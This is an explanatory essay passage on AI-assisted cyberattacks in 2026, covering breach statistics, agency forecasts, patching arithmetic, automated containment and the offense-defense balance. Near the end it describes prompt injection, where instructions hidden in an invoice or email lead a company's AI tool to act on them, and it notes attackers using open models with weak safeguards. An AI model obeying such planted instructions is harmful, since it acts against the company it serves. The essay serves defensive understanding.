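Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 reports to about 52, an increase of nearly eightfold at least. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

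The period fits the spread of ARTEX, which attackers were using by August and which was used against dozens of Japanese companies. A single popular tool could cause a sudden jump that fades once defenders learn to recognise the tool, whereas a general improvement in models would more likely produce a lasting rise. Sixteen days is too short to distinguish a temporary jump from a lasting rise.

Changes in reporting could explain part of the jump. The regulator counts reports on the day they arrive, so some of the October reports may concern breaches from weeks earlier. News of the attacks may have prompted companies to check their logs, or to report incidents they would once have kept quiet. Automated attacks also set off many alerts, so victims may notice a larger share of them. When intruders break into a supplier, each affected customer may file its own report.

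Even if 300 of the 830 reports came from customers of one supplier, that would not explain the whole increase, because the other 530 would still amount to 33 a day, about five times the spring rate. The number of breaches in Japan very probably rose sharply, but the share caused by AI is much less certain. A count of reports also doesn't measure how much harm each breach did.

### The NCSC's two November statements

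The NCSC's report of a marked rise seems to conflict with what it said three weeks earlier. On 3 November, officials said that AI was uncovering a surge of flaws but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

The NCSC's two statements are about different quantities. The earlier one compares exploitation with the number of flaws that software makers were finding, which was growing very quickly. The later one is about AI-assisted attacks, which had been rare. Suppose AI-assisted attacks rise from 10 a month to 40 while all other attacks stay at 140. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but the total has risen by only 20 percent, from 150 to 180. If the number of published flaws doubled in the same period, both statements would be true.

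The attackers also mostly did not use the newly found flaws. Martin quotes the NCSC's example of "a forgotten key or an unprotected API", meaning a password-like code left exposed or an unguarded connection between programs. An agent can find either in minutes, but neither would appear in a count of exploited software flaws. Some attackers may also have used ARTEX for work they previously did by hand, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total.

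Timing may explain the rest. The statement of 3 November accompanied a review of the year to August, and officials had three more weeks of autumn reports when they wrote the second statement.

### The subversive trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that attackers who gain speed, intensity or control in a hacking operation usually lose some of the other two. Speed is how soon the operation has its effect, intensity is how much harm it does, and control is how far the attacker can decide what happens.

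Maschmeyer traces the trade-off to how hacking works. Attackers have to turn a system they didn't build against its owner, without the owner noticing in time to stop them. Learning how the system behaves takes time, and an attacker who rushes may get a weak effect or the wrong one. A bigger effect usually requires access to more machines, which takes longer and gives the victim more chances to discover the intrusion.

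NotPetya spread quickly and did enormous damage, but its makers had little control over it, and it went far beyond Ukraine. GCHQ made the opposite choice at Belgacom and went in by stages. Mandiant's 2025 cases show a similar divide, with criminals aiming for immediate impact while some espionage tools stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Maschmeyer's argument would predict this, although criminals and spies would differ in patience even without a trilemma.

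AI agents could ease the trade-off because much of the delay comes from studying the victim's systems. An agent that reads faster than a person and works without breaks can learn as much in a day as a small team learns in a couple of weeks. The attacker would then have more control at any given speed, but would still have to choose between acting now and learning more first. AI would also not shorten delays that don't depend on skill, such as waiting for an administrator to log in or for the day on which a saboteur wants the power to go out.

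Today's automated attacks gain much of their speed by being less stealthy, so a victim who responds to security alerts in time can shut the intruder out. The FBI warns that attacks may end before defenders can respond, in which case the attacker no longer depends on secrecy. A gang copying files could then succeed even if it were detected, but a spy who wants to keep access for a year would still need to stay hidden.

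Even extortion requires some control after the damage is done. The JadePuffer attack was fast and destructive but probably worthless to the person who launched it, because paying could not have recovered the victim's data. AI therefore seems to have eased the trilemma more for quick theft than for attacks that depend on controlling the result.

### More attacks without better ones

The number of attacks and their quality can change separately. Suppose one organisation in five is careless about security, and a gang can break into only those. If it tries ten organisations a month, it succeeds twice. With AI agents, it might try 100 and succeed 20 times, but well-run organisations would be as safe as before. If AI instead made the gang skilled enough to break into half of the organisations it tried, ten attempts a month would lead to only five break-ins, but some of the victims would be well-run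 organisations.

The autumn attacks look more like the first case. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited. For large organisations, 88 percent of incidents in the year to August started in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Loui said many attackers were managing with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

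AI can increase the number of attacks while lowering their average quality, if it brings in beginners who couldn't previously attack anyone. Reported attacks may fall if the most skilled attackers improve, since victims don't report intrusions they haven't noticed. A fall in reports would therefore not necessarily be good news.

Attackers can sometimes make up for a lack of skill with more attempts, though. The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, which get less attention than a company's main products. A careful company might have 200 systems facing the internet and have forgotten to secure one. An intruder with time to check 20 of them at random has a 10 percent chance of checking the weak one, while an agent that checks all 200 is certain to find it. Even if the agent is no better than the person at exploiting the flaw,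 the company's risk is ten times higher. Joyce said persistence and focus were enough for his own hackers to get into most large networks, and agents make it easier to be persistent.

Attackers are also starting to use AI to build new software for each victim, which used to take a well-staffed unit. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly use such custom software. This makes attacks harder to attribute and count, because security companies have traditionally grouped attacks by the tools involved. The move to custom software had begun before AI agents were common. Cobalt Strike's Beacon, a commercial testing program popular with intruders, appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and in only 2 percent in 2025.

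### The NCSC's forecast to 2028

The NCSC expects AI mostly to increase the number of attacks. According to ABC News, the agency judged in its annual review that attackers are more likely to use AI to extend their existing methods than to find new flaws. Its separate assessment of the period to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), draws on classified intelligence as well as public research.

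British intelligence assessments use fixed terms for probability. On the usual scale, "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" at least 95 percent. The table gives the NCSC's main 2026 forecasts, including one made in June, from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, and two from the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

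| Forecast | The NCSC's term |
|---|---|
| AI acts as a force multiplier | Almost certain |
| AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors | Highly likely |
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in their cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely |
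| AI fundamentally changes the goals of hostile actors | Unlikely |

The ransomware forecast attracted the headlines, but a single attack would fulfil it, even a failed one, and malware can be "AI-powered" without being any more dangerous. Fancy Bear's 2025 malware queried a language model while it ran and worked no better than ordinary malware. The forecast about known flaws is more informative about the number of attacks. By November the NCSC was already describing attacks of this kind, so whether the forecast has come true by 2028 may depend on how large "at scale" has to be.

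Horne went further in his speech on 3 November, which Martin quotes as warning of a "real prospect" that incidents would soon become more numerous than ever before. "Real prospect" is not one of the official terms, so it is hard to say how probable he thought this was. He spoke four weeks before AISI announced that OpenAI's models had solved Zero Energy, which the NCSC called a "major step change". The next annual review should cover the year from September 2026, including the whole autumn rise. If Horne was right, the NCSC should receive far more than 1,831 reports in that year, provided it keeps counting them the same way.

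## How defenders would have to adapt

Most organisations set their patching routines when exploits took weeks to appear. Installing urgent updates within ten days was respectable, and security alerts could often wait until Monday. Both habits are riskier now that attackers sometimes have an exploit within a day and an AI agent can get through a network in a weekend.

### Ten days or twelve hours

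Suppose an organisation has 50 urgent flaws a year in its internet-facing systems. Attackers can exploit each flaw from day 1, and the organisation installs the patch on day 10. Each flaw is open to attack for nine days, for a total of 450 flaw-days a year (50 × 9). If the flaws appear at random times, at least one is open about 71 percent of the time (1 − e^(−450/365)).

Installing every patch within 12 hours would remove all 450 flaw-days, because no exploit would exist yet. The organisation's old routine would also have left it with no exposure if attackers still needed two weeks to write an exploit, so it has become less safe only because attackers are faster.

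The gain depends on patching nearly everything. If the organisation patches 48 of the flaws within 12 hours but can't update the equipment containing the other two for 180 days, those two add 358 flaw-days (2 × 179), about 80 percent of the original exposure. The organisation also can't patch a zero-day until the maker issues a fix.

In *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co warns that telling organisations to "patch faster" is not enough. A patch may not exist yet, testing takes time, and a temporary fix can be as much a commercial decision as a technical one. A retailer that switches off a vulnerable ordering system on a Saturday prevents attacks through that system but can't use it to take orders.

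Companies test updates because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A company that installs everything within 12 hours has little time to notice that an update is breaking other people's machines. It can reduce the risk by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later, but it needs enough similar machines for the first few to show how the update will affect the rest.

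Staffing is another limit. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees (168 ÷ 40 = 4.2), before allowing for holidays and sickness. A firm with one IT technician can't promise to install a patch released on a Friday night, unless the software updates itself.

The NCSC recommends switching on automatic updates, including for devices with built-in computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Where that isn't possible, the NCSC tells organisations to rank flaws by risk. Ranking makes sense because attackers exploit few of the flaws that researchers publish, but it takes time, and somebody has to guess which ones attackers will use. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC added that some old products no longer receive patches, so their owners need to replace them or get them back under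 support.

### The official advice of late 2026

The NCSC published its latest advice on 1 December, along with AISI's Zero Energy results. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) summarises the advice's three priorities for technical staff. Organisations should start with internet-facing systems, disconnecting any that don't need to be online and patching the rest "within hours (rather than days)". They should replace or disconnect old ones that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that intruders may already be inside. Everywhere else, they should strengthen logins, keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack.

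The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials (a government-backed minimum standard) or a stricter framework for important services. It also warned against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) came out at almost the same time. It starts from the view that tools such as ARTEX let attackers try more targets and more routes into each, without changing their methods or the flaws they look for. Most of its ten recommendations would have been sensible before AI. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, emphasized containment, which means cutting an intruder off from the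 rest of the network. For this, CISA recommends naming people in advance who may take approved and tested steps during an incident without asking permission.

The FBI went further on 5 December, advising organisations to automate basic containment. Their systems should cancel stolen logins and isolate affected machines, and staff should review those decisions afterwards. It also advised them to start with weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems, instead of fixing weaknesses in order of severity. AI agents are good at combining several minor weaknesses, but a severity ranking rates each one separately. It might place a serious flaw on an isolated test machine above a forgotten password that opens the backup server.

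| Measure | What it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Taking systems off the internet | Attackers who scan for anything open | Systems that customers need to reach; systems nobody remembers |
| Patching within hours | Exploits that attackers derive from patches | Zero-days; equipment without updates |
| Stronger logins, such as passkeys | Use of stolen or guessed passwords | Keys that programs use to log in to one another |
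| Limited privileges and a divided network | Movement from the first machine to the rest | Administrators' accounts that reach everything; mistakes in the set-up |
| Logs on a separate, protected system | Intruders who erase their traces | Logs that nobody reads |
| Tested backups | Permanent loss of encrypted files | Threats to publish stolen files |
| Automatic containment | Intrusions that would finish before staff respond | False alarms; intrusions that set off no alert |

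Many intruders don't need a software flaw, though patching gets much of the attention. CSIS cites figures showing that 82 percent of intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that weaknesses in logins and accounts played a material part in almost 90 percent of the investigations by Palo Alto Networks, a security company. AI agents use these weaknesses too. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models from four AI companies got into real systems during tests in summer 2026, most did so by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

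CSIS therefore recommends defence in depth, or several layers of protection, so that one flaw doesn't give an intruder the whole network. If an attacker has to pass three barriers and each stops 80 percent of attempts, only 0.8 percent of attempts get through all three (0.2³). But an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 55 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Against a persistent agent, then, layers mostly give the defender time and more chances to detect the attack.

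A divided network also works only if somebody sets it up correctly. Even AISI, with expert help, left a mistake when it set up Zero Energy. An ordinary company that has been adding to its network for 20 years probably has more such mistakes.

The FBI's notice also covers a risk from companies' own AI tools. An attacker can hide instructions in an invoice or a customer's email, and an AI tool that reads it may follow them. The FBI wants companies to design such tools so that they can't make payments, alter records or change settings without a person's approval. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, shortens this to "human sign-off for payments", which sounds as if it covers every payment, but the FBI's advice covers only internal AI tools that read untrusted material from outside. The safeguard also depends on the person checking each request,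 and somebody who approves 200 routine payments a day may not look closely at the next one.

### Joyce's advice, ten years later

Much of this repeats what Rob Joyce told defenders in 2016, when he ran TAO. He urged them to install patches, limit privileges, divide their networks and read their logs. He also warned that TAO would use even a brief opening, such as the time before a patch or a temporarily disabled defence. Schneier on Security reported that, in the same talk, Joyce said one-way monitoring systems caused trouble for his hackers. An intruder can't alter the records in such a system, so the defender can later find out what happened. CISA's recommendation to keep logs on a separate, protected system follows the same idea.

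The measures that troubled TAO also work against AI agents, but some organisations still haven't adopted them after ten years. They may lack money or staff, or may never have suffered an attack bad enough to persuade them. Another list of recommendations won't change that, but a higher chance of an attack might.

Some of the 2026 advice is new. Joyce's listeners didn't have AI tools that could act on an email from a stranger, and they had fewer programs logging in to one another with permanent keys. The FBI now recommends replacing these keys with short-lived ones that allow only a particular task. The biggest change is the time limit. An organisation could have followed Joyce's advice to patch and read its logs by doing both once a week, but that would not satisfy the NCSC or the FBI.

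### Seeing an attack and stopping it in time

AI agents have so far been easy to notice. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, says attackers who use these frameworks trade stealth for speed. The NCSC also expects attacks like those on Zero Energy to be detectable, but AISI's range had no defenders, so this judgement is untested.

An alert is useful only if somebody acts before the intruder finishes. If an agent needs three hours, as in the fastest ARTEX intrusions the FBI mentions, a team that looks at alerts every morning will usually be too late. A team on duty around the clock could respond in time if it investigates within an hour, but most organisations don't have such a team. They can pay a security company to monitor their alerts, or let software respond automatically.

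Automatic containment will sometimes shut down healthy systems. A hypothetical company that checks each of its 1,000 machines for intrusion once a day makes 365,000 checks a year. If the software is wrong once in 10,000 checks, it will isolate about 37 healthy machines a year. If the company suffers one real intrusion in that time, about 97 percent of the isolations will be mistakes.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the machines do. If stopping the real intrusion saves the company $1 million, automatic isolation saves money overall as long as each mistake costs less than about $27,000 ($1 million ÷ 36.5). Isolating an employee's laptop for an hour costs far less. Stopping a factory or a hospital's records system could cost much more, and in a hospital it could harm patients.

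The company could therefore isolate laptops and cancel logins automatically, but require a person's decision for critical servers. That person would have to be reachable at any hour and have authority to stop the service. CISA's preapproved actions are meant to provide that authority. The company could also wait for a second sign of intrusion before acting. If the second check is independent and raises a false alarm one time in ten, mistakes fall from 37 a year to about four, but the software will miss some real intrusions that show only one sign. The company would also have to prevent outsiders from deliberately triggering the shutdown.

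None of this requires an advanced AI model, since a fixed rule can cancel a login. AI agents that investigate an intrusion and choose their own response could in principle make fewer mistakes, but Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. An agent that breaks a server by mistake does more harm to a defender than to an attacker, because the defender has damaged the company it was supposed to protect, while the attacker has lost only one target among many.

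### Early access for defenders

Defenders have an advantage over criminals because AI companies want to help them. Project Glasswing let some defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI has introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Developers also run trusted-access schemes, in which they relax some of the usual refusals after checking a customer's identity and purpose.

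The benefit depends on how much gets fixed during the head start. Suppose a new model finds 3,000 serious flaws, and the software's maintainers can confirm and repair 20 each working day. The work would take 150 working days, or about seven months. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best closed ones. The maintainers would therefore finish one to three months after criminals got a similar model. Customers would still have to install the updates.

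Admitting more defenders would speed up the repairs but make a leak more likely. If each organisation has a 1 percent chance of leaking its access, there is about a 39 percent chance of at least one leak with 50 organisations, and a leak is almost certain with 1,000. A leaked login does less harm than leaked parameters because the developer can cancel it, but it could still give a criminal days or weeks with the best model available.

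A selective programme may also miss the organisations that most need help. Large technology companies already employ people to look for flaws, while the maker of a small hospital booking system may employ none. Small organisations benefit indirectly when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix widely used software, but those fixes don't repair the booking system. Unusual software like this also becomes more attractive to criminals as exploits become easier to develop.

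A commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues against treating Mythos as a single model that its developer can contain. It cites OpenAI's model and a system for finding flaws from China's 360 Digital Security Group, and predicts that the capability will spread. If so, a restricted release can delay criminals' access to it but not prevent it permanently.

### AI-assisted patching

Models can also write patches and test whether an update breaks anything. This matters because AI is finding flaws faster than people used to repair them. A model's patch needs checking because it may remove one symptom of a flaw and leave the cause, or disable something that customers rely on.

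AI will help less with getting the patch onto a customer's machines. Suppose the ten days in the earlier example consist of one day to notice the patch, three to test it, five to get approval and wait until the system can restart, and one to install it. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the technical work by 90 percent, or if the organisation stops waiting for approval.

| Change | Days to patch | Flaw-days a year |
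|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 450 |
| AI cuts noticing, testing and installing from 5 days to half a day | 5.5 | 225 |
| No waiting for approval or a restart | 5 | 200 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0 |

The organisation needs both changes to patch within 12 hours. Removing the wait helps slightly more than the AI tools and in principle costs nothing. But managers have to accept that systems will sometimes restart during the working day.

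### Machine-checked proofs

Patches would matter less if software had fewer flaws when it was released. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude first had to fix bugs it found in some of the libraries. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

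Testing can't give this kind of assurance. A small function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years, so testers try a sample, and an attacker may find a harmful input they left out. A proof uses logic to show that no input within the stated limits can cause the fault. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

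Proving software correct used to take too much labour for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. At that rate, 123 projects of the same size would take 2,460 person-years. This estimate shows why few developers tried, but it doesn't measure how much labour Claude saved, because the libraries and the properties are not comparable with seL4.

A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. Proofs about memory would have caught many of the flaws Mythos Preview found, but to catch the mistake that let intruders skip the second step of a login in Google's criminal zero-day case, somebody would also have had to specify how the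 login should work.

A proof about a library also cannot prevent weak passwords, exposed keys or badly configured firewalls. Many of the criminal attacks of 2026 exploited these weaknesses, so proofs would have stopped few of them. Proofs would be more useful against skilled future attackers, who may have many zero-days in common software.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. His post for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), starts from a remark by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker can find out whether an exploit works by trying it, and AI agents are good at tasks with such a clear result.

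Defenders often struggle to get money and permission for their work. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, relays Chismon's examples: getting money to replace an old server, persuading the people who run a system to allow time for patching, and getting approval to change a firewall when nobody is sure what might stop working. A company must also approve the budget for any AI product, and defence is only one of its many costs, while the attack is the attacker's whole job.

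The argument fits ordinary companies well but software makers less well, because much of a software maker's defensive work is technical and one repair can protect millions of customers. It also understates the difficulties attackers face, since extortionists have to persuade victims to pay, launder the money and avoid arrest. AI has not helped much with those problems either.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic agree that attackers might gain in the short term, but expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because developers can use models to fix mistakes before releasing code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this prediction, but developers do have a real advantage in being able to examine new code before any outsider sees it.

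Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offered a general explanation for this change over time in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). They argued that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *p*(1 − *p*). This number is highest when *p* is 50 percent, because at much lower values the attacker finds few flaws, and at much higher values the defender has already found most of them.

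This assumes that every flaw the defender finds gets repaired on every machine. If only a share *q* of the repairs reaches a particular customer, the number of usable flaws becomes 100 × *p*(1 − *pq*). The table shows how much this changes the result, rounded to whole flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Customer installs every fix | Customer installs 90% | Customer installs half |
|---|---|---|---|
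| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

Once both sides have excellent tools, a customer who installs every fix ends up much safer, but one who installs only half never reaches the point where better tools help, because each improvement gives the attacker more flaws to use. In reality, patches make this worse, since an attacker can learn about a flaw by studying the published fix. Chismon and Anthropic can therefore both be right in this model, but about different organisations.

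Fixing code before release avoids the installation problem because customers receive a version without the flaw, but it doesn't help copies already in use. Developers also keep making mistakes in new code, so the number of flaws will fall only if they check that code at least as carefully as attackers will.

Nobody has measured *p*, but models keep finding serious flaws that experts missed for decades, which suggests that both sides used to find only a small share. If so, the next few years could be the middle of the table, where attackers gain most. This is a guess from a very simple model that leaves out passwords and people and assumes both sides have equal tools. Glasswing is an attempt to give defenders a higher *p* than attackers during the dangerous period.

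The RUSI commentary adds that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to what people can still do better, such as applying niche skills, attacking physical equipment and using insiders. State units are better at all of these than mid-tier criminal groups, although criminals can also bribe employees. On this view, equal AI tools could eventually restore some of a state's lead over criminals.

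### The Five Eyes statement and Schneier's reply

Governments have mostly repeated old advice with more urgency. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said in a joint statement that advanced AI would transform both attack and defence. Martin quotes them as saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies recommended using AI to find flaws earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond to incidents faster.

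By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The agencies' timing therefore looks about right for both the discovery of flaws and the arrival of AI-assisted attacks, but it is too early to say whether either amounts to a transformation.

Shortly after the statement, Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that he agreed with the recommendations, but that security professionals had been making them for decades. He spends much of the essay explaining why he doesn't expect controls on the models to work. He argues that refusals will fail because people will share open models that don't refuse. Requiring models to report malicious users will fail for the same reason, and he thinks it could gain defenders "a few months at best". He also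 considers it impossible to remove the dangerous knowledge, because what a model needs to find and repair flaws is enough to exploit them.

Schneier overstates his case when he says that smaller open models are just as good as the leading closed ones, since AISI's tests found them four to six months behind. His conclusion holds up better, because that lag is close to the few months he allows. The argument about knowledge is strong for finding flaws but weaker for carrying out a whole attack. A developer could offer a tool that reviews a customer's own code but can't be used against other people's networks, though only while the developer controls the model.

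He concludes that AI has to be part of the defence. That seems hard to avoid if attackers will get the models anyway, but the installation problem remains. More warnings, even ten times as many, won't make an organisation much safer if it can't act on the ones it gets today.

### Who is left exposed

The NCSC has warned of a divide between organisations that can keep pace with AI-assisted attacks and those that can't, as City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports. Small organisations are at a disadvantage because security has fixed costs. Five people providing round-the-clock cover cost about the same at a company of 100 employees as at one of 10,000, but they would make up 5 percent of the smaller company's workforce and 0.05 percent of the larger one's.

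Small organisations can avoid some of this by using online services instead of running their own servers. A ten-person accountancy firm whose email is with a large provider doesn't have to patch a mail server, because the provider does it for all its customers. The firm still has to protect its logins and computers. It also depends on the provider's security, and an intruder who gets into a supplier may reach thousands of its customers, as the attackers who compromised ConnectWise's backup service tried to do.

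New Zealand's cyber security agency (NCSC New Zealand) tells organisations to assume that intruders will get in at some point. This assumption helps a small firm with little money set practical priorities. A copy of its files that intruders can't reach, and a tested plan for restoring them, will limit the damage from many kinds of attack, including those the firm can't detect. These measures won't help if the intruder threatens to publish clients' records.

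Owners of old systems have a different problem, because even skilled staff have no patch to install. The NCSC's forecast of large-scale AI attacks on old technology applies to them most, and Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) also reported it. In November the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

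Replacing old technology early is expensive. Suppose a hospital keeps each scanner for 15 years, but the maker supports the software for only ten. If the hospital buys scanners at a steady rate, a third of them are unsupported at any given time. Replacing each one after ten years would solve this but raise the yearly cost by half. The hospital could instead keep the old scanners off the internet and let them communicate with only one or two other machines. That is much cheaper, but doctors in other buildings still need the images, and the hospital has to protect each connection it adds for them.
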